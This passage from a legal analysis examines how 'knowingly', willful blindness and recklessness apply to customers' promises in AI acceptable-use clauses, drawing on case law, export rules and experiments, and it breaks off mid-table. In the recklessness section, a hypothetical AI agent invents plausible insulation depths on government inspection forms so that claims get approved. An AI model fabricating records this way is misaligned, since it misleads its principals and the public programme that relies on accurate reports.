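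The wording of the Model Penal Code somewhat supports the view that the payments company wrongs people knowingly. If its conduct is running the tool for a month, and the result is that honest people lose access to a service, that result is practically certain. Not knowing their names seems a poor excuse. Someone who poisons one bottle on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will buy it, but we would still say he poisoned the buyer knowingly.

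The main argument on the other side is that this makes knowledge depend on volume. The chance of at least one false flag in *n* checks is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

A small firm that runs 100 checks with the same tool has a 39% chance of wrongly refusing someone, so it doesn't know that it will. The chance reaches 99% at 919 checks, which the payments company runs in under four hours. Yet every applicant to either firm faces the same 0.5% risk. A much larger company that ran 10 million checks with a tool fifty times as accurate would also refuse about 1,000 honest people, so judging knowledge by total errors would make it just as much a knowing wrongdoer.

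A knowledge threshold also doesn't take into account whether the harm is justified. If the company's staff used to refuse 2% of applicants by mistake, the tool wrongly refuses about 3,000 fewer honest people a month. The company still meets the threshold, because it knows that the tool wrongly refuses about 1,000 others.

The share of flags that are false can matter more than the 0.5% rate, and it depends on how many real fraudsters the tool catches. If it catches 4,000 a month alongside 1,000 false flags, one flag in five is false, and the company can reasonably believe that any given person it refuses is a fraudster. If it catches only 100, then 1,000 of its 1,100 flags are false, or 91%. An employee who understands the figures in this second case is aware of a high probability that the next flagged applicant is honest. Under the Code's high-probability rule, that normally counts as knowing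 it. This resolves the statistical puzzle, because the company then has knowledge about each person it refuses.

Where most flags are correct, a court would probably not read "knowingly" on its own as covering statistical knowledge. Otherwise almost every large customer would be in breach from its first day, which the parties are unlikely to have meant. American tort law supports this reading. The Restatement (Third) of Torts treats substantially certain harm as intended, but would confine that rule to harm to a particular victim or someone in a small, localised group.

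A provider that wants its clause to cover the 1,000 people has to say so. It could add that a customer knows of a harm "if it knows that the system is practically certain to cause that harm to someone, whether or not it can identify the person". The clause should then state the period or number of checks over which to judge this, because whether harm is practically certain depends on that choice. A customer that wants the opposite could add that "awareness of a general error rate is not knowledge that any person has been wronged".

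A better solution is to make the clause depend on whether the customer knows the error rate. The clause could require the company to stop using the tool for automatic refusals "once it knows that the tool wrongly flags more than 0.1% of the people checked in any month". At 200,000 checks, that allows 200 errors. A rate is an ordinary fact, so nobody has to decide whether the company knowingly wronged people it couldn't name. The same standard would also apply to small and large firms.

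### How an organisation knows a fact

A company has no mind, so the law has to decide which people's knowledge counts as the company's. Diamantis's *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge*, a short piece on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, sets out three approaches. The control test, the narrowest, counts only what senior people know. Respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", counts what any single employee knows. The collective knowledge doctrine adds together what different employees know, so a company can be treated as knowing something that no single employee knows.

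*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces the second approach in American criminal law to a 1909 Supreme Court decision, which allowed courts to attribute agents' knowledge and purposes to their corporation. It also points out that this leaves a gap, because managers could divide the work so that no employee ever learned enough to be guilty.

The collective knowledge doctrine addresses this gap. Its leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). US banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, gave a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals at the time.

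The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank but acquitted its co-defendants, McDonough and two head tellers. The First Circuit upheld the conviction and called the instruction necessary because large corporations divide knowledge among their staff.

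The case supports the doctrine less strongly than it first appears to. Diamantis says that no employee knew enough to see that the bank had to report. But the opinion records testimony that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that the court seemingly relied on her state of mind, so ordinary respondeat superior would have been enough.

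### How later courts narrowed the doctrine

Later courts have been more willing to combine employees' knowledge than their intent. Nyquist and colleagues cite a 1990 ruling involving LBS Bank, in which the court accepted that a company has the collective knowledge of its employees but said that specific intent can't be aggregated in the same way. In 2015, a judge let an indictment of the utility PG&E stand although prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. At trial, however, the jury could find that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had.

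Prosecutors have also become less enthusiastic about arguments based on collective knowledge. In 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct, not "collective knowledge theories".

The D.C. Circuit's 2010 decision is the most useful one for acceptable use clauses because it involved both fraud and breach of contract. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired SAIC, a contractor, to advise it on recycling radioactive material. SAIC promised that it had no conflicts of interest and would disclose any that arose, but it was working with companies that had a stake in the recycling. The trial judge told the jury to treat the knowledge of all SAIC's employees as one pool. The jury found against SAIC, and after the judge tripled the damages and added penalties, the company owed about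 $6.5 million under the False Claims Act.

The D.C. Circuit set aside the fraud judgment. It objected that the instruction would let a jury find a knowing falsehood even if nobody at SAIC knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. That would punish "negligence or mistake by another name". The court added that a company whose structure kept it from learning the truth might still be liable for deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

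But the court upheld the verdict for breach of contract. SAIC's promises to avoid and disclose conflicts did not depend on who knew what, so the mistake about collective knowledge did not affect that verdict. If SAIC had promised only not to "knowingly" work under a conflict, the same dispute about pooling knowledge could have arisen over the contract claim.

### One team sees the errors, another signs

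Suppose the payments company's error logs show that nine in ten flags against people with two surnames are false. Its analysts read the logs and know that the company refuses these people automatically, but they have never seen the use clause. A company lawyer who has never seen the logs signed the clause, and certifies to the provider each quarter that the company knows of no fault that causes false refusals.

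The division of work makes little difference to the ban on knowingly refusing people on false grounds. The analysts have all the knowledge the ban requires, and respondeat superior attributes that knowledge to the company. They don't need to know that a contract forbids the refusals, just as the Code normally doesn't require an offender to know that an act is a crime.

The certificate is a harder case. It is false, because the company knows of a fault through its analysts. But nobody *knowingly* gave a false certificate, since the analysts didn't know about the certificate and the lawyer didn't know about the fault. Nyquist and colleagues use a similar example, in which one employee certifies that no conflict of interest exists and another knows that one does. They conclude that the company may escape criminal liability for a false statement.

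| Whose knowledge counts | "Knowingly refuse a service on false grounds" | "Knowingly give a false certificate" |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers' only (control test) | breach only if a senior manager knows of the false flags | breach only if a senior manager knows of the fault and the certificate |
| Any one employee's (respondeat superior) | breach, because the analysts know | no breach, because nobody knows both facts |
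| All employees' added together (collective knowledge) | breach | breach |

The provider can avoid the problem by leaving "knowingly" out of the promise about certificates. A false certificate is then a breach, as SAIC's broken promises were, even if the lawyer was honest. The parties can also define whose knowledge counts. A customer will prefer a short list of named people, but the provider should at least insist that it include whoever reads the error logs.

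### Diamantis's middle position

Diamantis thinks respondeat superior lets companies escape by spreading information thinly, while collective knowledge treats them as if they had drawn every possible conclusion from everything their staff know. The proposal in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* starts from the difference between information and knowledge. Someone holding $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether they have five dollars, but doesn't know until they add it up. (They have $4.94.)

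On this account, a company knows whatever any employee knows at work, plus any conclusion that is not too distant from what its employees know. Distance depends on effort and obviousness. Effort is measured by what it would cost the company to build and run a system that put the conclusion in front of an employee. Obviousness depends on how many similar companies have such a system. To keep this from becoming a negligence test, Diamantis would count a conclusion as known only if the effort were very small and a large majority of similar companies had such a system.

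The payments company didn't send the analysts' monthly figures to the lawyer before each certificate, though this would have taken almost no effort. The company knew that its certificate was false if nearly all payments companies take this step, but it probably didn't know if hardly any do.

The proposal is more sensible than either extreme, but awkward to use in a contract. Diamantis expects courts to hear expert evidence about compliance costs and industry practice, and concedes that the test would be more expensive to apply and less predictable than existing tests. That may be tolerable in a prosecution, but it is disproportionate when a provider is deciding whether to suspend an account. A drafter can get much of the benefit by listing sources of the customer's knowledge, such as by stating that the customer "knows what its error logs, complaint records and audit reports show".

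Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to turn a similar idea into a number. Each way of finding out a fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search time ÷ reference time)

The company's score for a fact is the highest score among its methods of finding it, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the reference time is one hour and the threshold is 0.8. An AI search that takes a minute and is wrong 8% of the time scores about 0.90, so the company knows the fact. If its best method is instead to have staff spend 100 hours in an archive to reach an equally reliable answer, the score is about 0.01, and the company doesn't know the fact.

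Perrier is right that AI search weakens the excuse that a fact was buried in the files. But the score measures how easily a company could find something out, so a company with a good search tool would "know" millions of facts that nobody had any reason to look up. The formula is therefore more convincing as a test of what a company should have known, which is one of the uses Perrier has in mind.

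### When only an algorithm has seen the facts

Companies increasingly leave tasks like reading error logs to software. Suppose the payments company replaces its analysts with an AI agent, which finds the problem with two surnames and files a report that nobody opens. Respondeat superior attributes employees' knowledge to the company, but an AI agent isn't an employee. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Diamantis warns that this rewards companies for automating too early, because they can be liable for what their staff know but not for what their algorithms detect.

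Diamantis has proposed two remedies. *The Extended Corporate Mind* adapts the philosophical theory that a person's mind can include aids such as a calculator or an address book, and extends the corporate mind to a company's algorithms. The Oxford post gives the practical rule that a company using algorithms in place of employees should count as having the same mental states as a company that does the same things through staff. An analyst who wrote the report would have known what it said, so under this rule the payments company knows too.

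Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, reaches a similar result by comparing algorithms to workers. On this view, a company that substantially controls an algorithm and substantially benefits from it should be liable for the harm it causes, as if the algorithm were a human employee. The test is harder to apply to a hosted AI model, because the provider trains and runs the model while the customer decides what it does. Both benefit, so both might count as the model's employer.

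These are proposals for courts and legislatures, but the parties to a contract can adopt the same result by defining knowledge to include "anything recorded by an automated system that the customer uses to monitor the service". Without those words, a customer could argue that it lacked knowledge because no person ever read the report.

### What notice changes

A customer can acquire knowledge on the day a warning or complaint arrives. Suppose the payments company has refused an applicant, and she writes on 3 March, enclosing a police letter that confirms someone else used her name. Before that date, the company knew only that some of its flags were wrong. Once an employee has read the letter, the company knows that its flag on her is wrong, and if it refuses her again in April, it does so knowingly.

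Her letter doesn't make the February refusal a knowing one. But what a company does after notice can be evidence of its earlier attitude. The Bank of New England learned on 7 August 1984 that McDonough's withdrawals were under investigation and reportable. It had about a week left to report the latest withdrawal, made on 31 July, but reported nothing until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The First Circuit allowed the jury to consider this delay when deciding whether the bank's earlier failures to report had been willful.

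A company learns from a notice only what the notice shows. The police letter is not evidence about the other honest people the company refused in February. But if the provider writes that the tool misreads double surnames, the company learns about a whole group. An unsupported complaint may be very weak evidence, since real fraudsters complain too. If only one complaint in five is right, reading a complaint doesn't make the company aware of a high probability that the flag was false.

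A clause can settle these points in advance:

> The customer must provide a public address for complaints. Five working days after a notice reaches that address, the customer is treated as knowing the facts it states, if the notice identifies the person or fault concerned and includes supporting evidence. This does not apply if the customer has investigated and recorded good reasons to believe the notice is wrong. A customer with this knowledge must not rely on the disputed result.

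The public address prevents arguments about which employee read the complaint, and the five days give the company time to check it. Requiring evidence makes it harder for a competitor to put the company in breach by sending hundreds of vague accusations. The exception for recorded reasons protects a company that investigates a complaint and honestly rejects it, but not one that ignores it.

Because the last sentence of the clause attaches a consequence to the knowledge, the provider doesn't have to show that some other term forbade what the company went on to do. The provider can also send notices itself, so if it finds the problem with double surnames in its own tests, it doesn't have to wait for an applicant to complain.

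A clause that relies only on complaints will miss most of the harm if few people complain. About 3.5% of users banned by Anthropic appeal. If the same share of the 1,000 honest applicants complained, the company that refused them would hear from about 35. The real figure could be higher, since many banned users know they broke the rules and so have less reason to appeal. It could also be lower, since a rejected applicant may never find out that an AI tool was involved. Requiring the company to tell applicants why it refused them, and where to complain, would bring more of these errors to its attention.

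## Willful blindness

A clause that forbids only knowing misuse gives customers a reason to avoid learning about misuse. For example, a company can switch off logs that would show a client committing fraud. The doctrine of willful blindness treats some people who avoided learning a fact as if they knew it.

Suppose a company uses a provider's AI model to make phone calls in cloned voices, and has promised that it "shall not knowingly supply calls for fraud". One client orders 40,000 calls a month, all to people over 75. Two of these people complain that a caller who sounded like their grandson asked for bail money. The sales director now thinks the client is very likely a fraudster, and tells the engineers to stop recording the client's calls.

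### The two requirements in Global-Tech

The most influential American test for willful blindness comes from the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It sold the copies to Sunbeam, which resold them in the United States. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe its patent. That claim requires knowledge of the infringement, but SEB had no direct proof that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998.

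The Court held that willful blindness was enough. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha met both requirements. It had researched the market and thought SEB's technology valuable enough to copy. It copied an overseas model of SEB's fryer, and its chief executive, who held US patents himself, knew that such models usually carry no US patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer whether it could safely sell its fryer, but didn't mention that the fryer was a copy. The Court could think of no motive for this omission except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

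The lower court asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because indifference requires no "active efforts" to stay ignorant. The sales director meets the Court's stricter test, since she thinks fraud is very likely and has stopped the recordings. If she had let the recordings continue but never listened to one, it would be less certain that she met it.

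According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Supreme Court applied the criminal law doctrine of willful blindness to a civil patent case for the first time. A court interpreting "knowingly" in a contract could follow that decision, but doesn't have to.

### A car from Tijuana

The best-known criminal case is 35 years older. In a Tijuana bar, a stranger offered to sell marijuana to a man named Jewell and his friend, then offered them $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell drove the car, which had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that he hadn't known about the drugs, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment.

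In *United States v. Jewell*, the trial judge told the jury that it could convict if Jewell's ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the conviction, nine to four (Browning, 1976). The majority opinion relied on the Model Penal Code's rule that a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't.

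Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge, pointed out in dissent that the jury had not been told either half of the Code's rule. He described a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. Even if the child deliberately takes it home without learning what is inside, he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, now requires both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the truth. It also excludes defendants who actually believed otherwise or were merely careless or foolish.

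The Code doesn't require avoidance. If the sales director leaves the recordings on, never plays them and keeps taking the client's money, the Code probably treats her as knowing of the fraud, but *Global-Tech* may not. But if the client shows her a forged contract with a charity and she believes it, the Code excuses her, even if her belief was foolish.

### Whether the willfully blind are as culpable

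Browning justified the doctrine by claiming that deliberate ignorance and actual knowledge are "equally culpable". The claim is appealing because both wrongdoers do the same thing and cause the same harm, and the willfully blind person created the only difference between them. Browning added that drug traffickers would exploit any defence of deliberate ignorance. This concern about incentives is a good reason for the rule, but it doesn't show that the two are equally to blame.

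Douglas Husak and Craig Callender (1994), in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, accept that some wilfully ignorant people are as culpable as people who know. The strongest cases are people who have good reason to suspect the truth, could easily check it, and stay ignorant in order to have a defence. But Husak and Callender object to convicting even these people under a statute that requires knowledge, because they think the state should punish people only under laws that already cover what they did. Kennedy made a similar objection in *Jewell*, and again in 2011 as the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*.

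This objection is weaker for contracts, because the parties can define knowledge to include willful blindness. If they haven't, the customer can still argue that it promised only to avoid knowing misuse, and that any ambiguity should count against the provider, which drafted the clause.

Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) distinguishes foxes from ostriches. A fox stays ignorant as part of a plan to do wrong and get away with it. An ostrich avoids the truth because it would force a painful decision. Luban then asks what the ostrich would have done on learning the truth. The sales director is a fox if she stopped the recordings so that she could keep selling and later deny everything. She is an ostrich if she stopped them because hearing even one call would make her drop a client that brings in a third of the company's revenue. In that case she seems less culpable than a director who has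 heard the calls and carries on.

She is seriously culpable, because she knew that pensioners were probably losing their savings and chose the revenue over finding out. But she is less culpable than someone who hears the victims and continues, even though she made sure she never had to face that decision. It is also very hard to prove what she would have done had she found out, which makes Luban's distinction more useful for judging people than for drafting clauses.

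Alexander Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, argues that culpability depends on how badly someone has breached a duty to inform themselves. On this view, willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge only when the breach is serious enough. This explains why the two don't seem equally culpable when someone has a good reason not to look. For example, an employee of a therapy app may strongly suspect from a billing record that a user is defrauding his employer, but not open the user's therapy chats because the company promised never to read them. She deliberately avoids the truth but does little or nothing wrong.

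Willful blindness can also be worse than knowledge. A manager who designs a sales process so that nobody learns what a hundred suspicious clients are doing may be more culpable than a junior clerk who knowingly processes one fraudulent order for fear of losing his job. The claim therefore holds for Luban's foxes but not as a general rule.

### Knowledge in bribery and export law

Compliance law mostly avoids this debate by defining knowledge broadly. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids companies from bribing foreign officials, directly or through an agent. A company that pays a consultant a suspiciously large fee rarely sees what the consultant does with it. Since 1988, the act has therefore treated a person as knowing of a circumstance if they are "aware of a high probability of the existence of such circumstance", unless they actually believe it does not exist.

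Prosecutors can prove awareness indirectly. Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* describes the evidence against an investor in United States v. Kozeny (2011). He knew that corruption was pervasive in the country and that privatisations there were especially risky. He had also seen press reports that his business partner had acted corruptly, and he had put shell companies between himself and that partner.

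US export rules have used similar wording since 1996. Under 15 CFR 772.1, knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Authorities can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. Avoidance is a separate requirement in *Global-Tech*, but under the export rules it is evidence of knowledge.

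| Standard | Must be aware of a high probability | Must have avoided the truth | Honest contrary belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to Jewell's jury | not mentioned | yes | not mentioned |
| *Global-Tech* | yes | yes | not mentioned |
| Model Penal Code | yes | no | excuses |
| Foreign Corrupt Practices Act | yes | no | excuses |
| US export rules | yes | no, but avoidance is evidence | not mentioned |

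Other definitions set a lower threshold. *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), a proposal from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" and added a "reasonable person" standard, but the current definition keeps the old wording. Treasury's *Knowledge* (2024), part of its rule on American investment in sensitive foreign technology, lists "reason to know" alongside actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability. That is close to a negligence standard. A drafter borrowing a definition from compliance law needs to copy the whole text, because "knowledge" alone could mean any of these.

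### Red flags and AI chips

The export rules add guidance on "red flags", circumstances that should make a seller suspicious, because a definition of knowledge doesn't by itself make anyone look for facts. One example from BIS is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. An exporter can usually rely on what its customer says unless there is a red flag, in which case it has to ask questions and decide whether the answers explain it. An exporter that goes ahead without an explanation risks being found to have had knowledge.

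BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying what a product is for. Such a policy doesn't protect the company, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. Even failing to set up procedures for passing employees' suspicions to senior officials could count as self-blinding. The payments company whose analysts never told its lawyer about the false flags might therefore have had trouble under export law.

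In May 2025, BIS applied this approach to AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists 11 new red flags. They include a buyer with almost no online presence, a data centre that can't confirm it has enough electricity to run the chips, and a cloud company that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. If a cloud company in Malaysia tells a chip seller that it never asks where its users are based, that ignorance is a reason for the seller to investigate. BIS suggests asking for written assurances and, as a best practice for data centres, visiting the site or using independent auditors.

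BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued the same day, explains that a seller may need a licence when it knows that the chips will train an AI model for a company based in China or another listed country, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A third document concerned Chinese-designed chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend chips, that had probably been made in breach of US rules. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this document as conferring the agency's own knowledge on industry. A company that uses the chips after such a notice can hardly claim that it didn't know about the probable breach.

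A seller rarely learns what a foreign customer's model is ultimately for, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 no longer depends on this. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000. One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores about 15,800, so this is roughly 760 of them:

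12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The rule still depends on what the exporter knows, but a data centre's client list is much easier to check than a client's military plans. The rule also formally removed an export category that the previous administration had created for AI model weights, so the new licence requirement covers chips and related technology but not the models.

Red flags mainly help sellers who want to obey the law. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes prosecutions involving relabelled goods and companies that appeared legitimate. A careful seller might miss such a scheme and would then lack knowledge. But large companies now have more reason to ensure that suspicions reach their leadership. Prickett (2026) reports in *Nvidia clamps down on export rules* that Nvidia has created a board committee to oversee export controls. This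 makes it harder for directors to say later that they were not told.

### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Experiments suggest that many people avoid inconvenient facts even when finding out is free. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) asked 19 people to choose between two options. One gave the participant $6 and a stranger $1, and the other gave each $5. Fourteen (74%) chose the equal split.

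For another 32 people, the researchers hid what the stranger would get. The first option still paid the chooser $6 and the second $5, but there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which would make the $6 option better for both. Anyone could find out for free by clicking a button. Fourteen people (44%) didn't click. For 16 of the 32, the payments were the same as in the first version, and only six of those 16 (38%) chose the equal split.

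These groups were small, and later studies found a smaller effect. In *Ignorance by Choice*, Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When given the choice, 40% of participants avoided the information, and the share of generous choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it automatically. People who chose to find out made generous choices about 7 percentage points more often than people who were simply told. That fits the idea that some people stay ignorant to have an excuse, although others may just not bother to click.

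A clause that covers only knowing misuse gives customers the same excuse. If they behave like these participants, many will never learn enough to be in breach, and some of them would have behaved better if they had been told. Adding willful blindness to the clause may not help much. In the original experiment, the chance of harming the stranger was 50%, which is arguably not the high probability that willful blindness requires, and failing to click a button is hardly the active effort it requires. Most participants who stayed ignorant would count as reckless at worst.

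The findings support sending customers information rather than just making it available. For example, a provider could email the voice company a monthly summary of suspicious calls instead of putting the figures on a dashboard that the company doesn't have to open.

But the participants were individuals deciding about a few dollars, with no law or contract to worry about. A company with lawyers and a reputation might look more carefully. It might also look less, because under such a clause knowledge creates liability as well as the discomfort it caused in the experiment.

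### AI services that nobody watches

Many AI services keep little or no record of how people use them, often for good reasons. Under zero data retention, for example, a provider agrees not to store a business customer's prompts and answers once the model has responded. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records may insist on this. Neither party suspects misuse, and the arrangement protects patients, so neither is willfully blind. The provider can still run an automated check on each request before discarding it, and the hospital can keep its own record of which employee opened which file.

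Now suppose the hospital hears that staff are using the tool to read celebrities' records, and it switches off its log of who opened which records, citing patient privacy. The stated reason is the same, but the hospital has acted after a specific warning and removed the information that would have protected the patients. The timing is good evidence that it was avoiding knowledge of the misuse. A change that affects only the person under suspicion is also good evidence of avoidance, as when the sales director stopped recording a single client.

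The hardest customer to judge is one that never kept records. BIS tells exporters not to cut off information that reaches them "in the normal course of business", but a new voice-cloning company could avoid recording calls from the day it opens and advertise to clients "who value discretion". The company may be almost certain that some clients are fraudsters without suspecting any particular one. This is again the problem of statistical knowledge, which willful blindness doesn't solve because the doctrine requires a belief about a particular fact.

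Resale makes it easier for everyone to stay ignorant of who the users are. The provider sees requests from one business account, the integrator that built the product sees its own clients, and one of those clients may resell the service to people neither company has heard of. A long chain doesn't prove that anyone is avoiding the truth, but a provider could apply the red flag about cloud companies to integrators and treat an integrator's inability to say who its users are as a reason to ask further questions.

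Secrecy rules on classified networks may prevent a provider from seeing how a government uses its model. The provider knew this when it signed the contract, so in one sense it chose not to see. But it is not willfully blind unless it believes that a particular misuse is highly probable. It would be willfully blind if its security-cleared engineers reported probable misuse and it withdrew them to avoid hearing more. The government can see its own use, so a clause that binds the government depends on what its officials knew or avoided learning, regardless of what the provider could see.

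A clause can include willful blindness without forcing every customer to keep logs:

> The customer knows a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact exists, unless it actually believes otherwise. If the customer reduces its records after receiving specific evidence of misuse, it is presumed to know of that misuse unless it shows another good reason for the reduction.

The first sentence follows the Model Penal Code, so it also covers a sales director who leaves the recordings on and never plays them. The second puts the burden of proof on the customer, which is fair because the customer knows why it changed its records. The hospital that never stored prompts has nothing to explain, and a company that deletes recordings because a new privacy law requires it can cite that law. The sales director would have to explain why the only client she stopped recording was the one pensioners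 had complained about.

### The Minab school strike

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

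Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

That statement is an admission of ignorance, which is not the same as willful blindness. The test in *Global-Tech* would require Anthropic to have believed that a particular fact was highly probable, such as that Claude was helping to select targets from outdated intelligence, and to have taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The statement shows neither. Both a company that asked and received no answer and one that never asked can truthfully say they don't know.

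The day before the war began, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, so the company was also in a poor position to demand answers. After the strike, however, press reports linking Claude to the system would be a red flag under an approach like the export rules', and a provider that could still influence the system's use would have to make enquiries before continuing to supply it.

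Even full knowledge of Claude's role in the strike might not establish a breach of Anthropic's terms. The weapons restriction Anthropic had kept concerned lethal autonomous warfare, so the strike may have fallen outside it if a human made the final decision.

The reports of ignored warnings raise the separate question of whether the officials who planned the strike were willfully blind. They could have been if someone had told them that the building was probably a school and they deliberately avoided checking. If they relied on an old database without suspecting that it was wrong, they were at most negligent.

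## Recklessness and delegation to AI agents

A customer is willfully blind only if it believes misuse is highly probable. A reckless customer is aware of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway, even if it expects nothing to go wrong. The recklessness standard suits AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and sometimes take shortcuts nobody asked for.

Suppose a US federal programme pays an insulation company for each home it insulates. The crews photograph a gauge showing the insulation's depth, and an AI agent uses the photographs to fill in and submit inspection forms. The operations manager has told the agent to "get every claim approved first time". When a photograph is missing, the agent should ask the crew for it, but it sometimes invents a plausible depth instead, which nobody at the company wants. The company has promised its AI provider that it will not "recklessly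 submit false records".

### What makes a risk reckless

Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts recklessly only if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Oregon's definition is almost the same (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025).

The Code sets no percentage for a substantial risk. The seriousness of the harm also counts, so a 17% chance of a spelling mistake on a form would hardly matter. Someone who puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a friend and pulls the trigger has about the same chance of shooting the friend. That chance is far below a high probability, but taking it is plainly reckless because the friend may die.

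A substantial risk can be justifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's drafters on a surgeon whose operation is likely to kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless if the patient has no safer chance of survival. The insulation company has a much weaker justification if it could stop the false forms by blocking any that lack a photograph.

Conscious disregard separates recklessness from negligence. Before launch, the manager tested the agent on 200 old jobs and read that it had invented a depth on eight of them. If she then launched it unchanged, she disregarded a risk she knew about. She can be reckless even if she thought the risk was justified, since otherwise the most callous people would be the hardest to find reckless. If she had never tested the agent or heard of the problem, she would be negligent at most.

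### Recklessness in civil law

Civil courts sometimes call people reckless even if they never noticed the risk. The leading American example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007). A federal law requires a company to notify a consumer when it takes an adverse action, such as charging more for insurance, because of a credit report. Safeco did not notify some new customers, because it thought the law didn't apply to a customer's first quoted rate. Consumers could claim extra damages if the violation was willful.

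The Court held that a willful violation includes a reckless one, and that recklessness means taking an unjustifiably high risk that is known or so obvious that it should be known. Safeco had misread the law but was not reckless, because, as WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Decision Regarding Standard for “Willful” Violations of the FCRA* explains, its reading was not "objectively unreasonable". The text gave that reading some support, and no appeals court had rejected it.

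Companies that do business with the US government already face a recklessness standard under the False Claims Act, whose definition of "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to prove that a company specifically intended to defraud it.

In United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu (2023), the Supreme Court considered what state of mind makes a company liable under the False Claims Act. Whistleblowers accused pharmacy chains of reporting their full retail prices to government health programmes as their "usual and customary" prices, although many customers paid much less. The companies replied that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have read it their way, whatever they had believed at the time.

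The Court unanimously rejected this defence. It held that the act's knowledge requirement depends on what the defendant actually thought when it submitted the claim. A company acts with reckless disregard if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway. The Court left open whether the act also covers a company that overlooked an obvious risk.

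The two approaches lead to different results when a rule is ambiguous. Suppose the insulation programme requires a "measured" depth. The manager thinks estimates probably don't qualify but submits them, and a lawyer later finds a reasonable argument that they do. That argument could excuse the company under *Safeco*'s approach but not under *SuperValu*'s. *SuperValu*'s approach is fairer for use clauses, which are often ambiguous, because customers can't benefit from excuses they think of afterwards. But it is harder to enforce, since the provider may need internal emails to show what the customer believed.

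The difference also matters when the customer misjudges the facts.

| What the manager does before launch | Reckless if she must be aware of the risk | Reckless if an obvious risk is enough |
|---|---|---|
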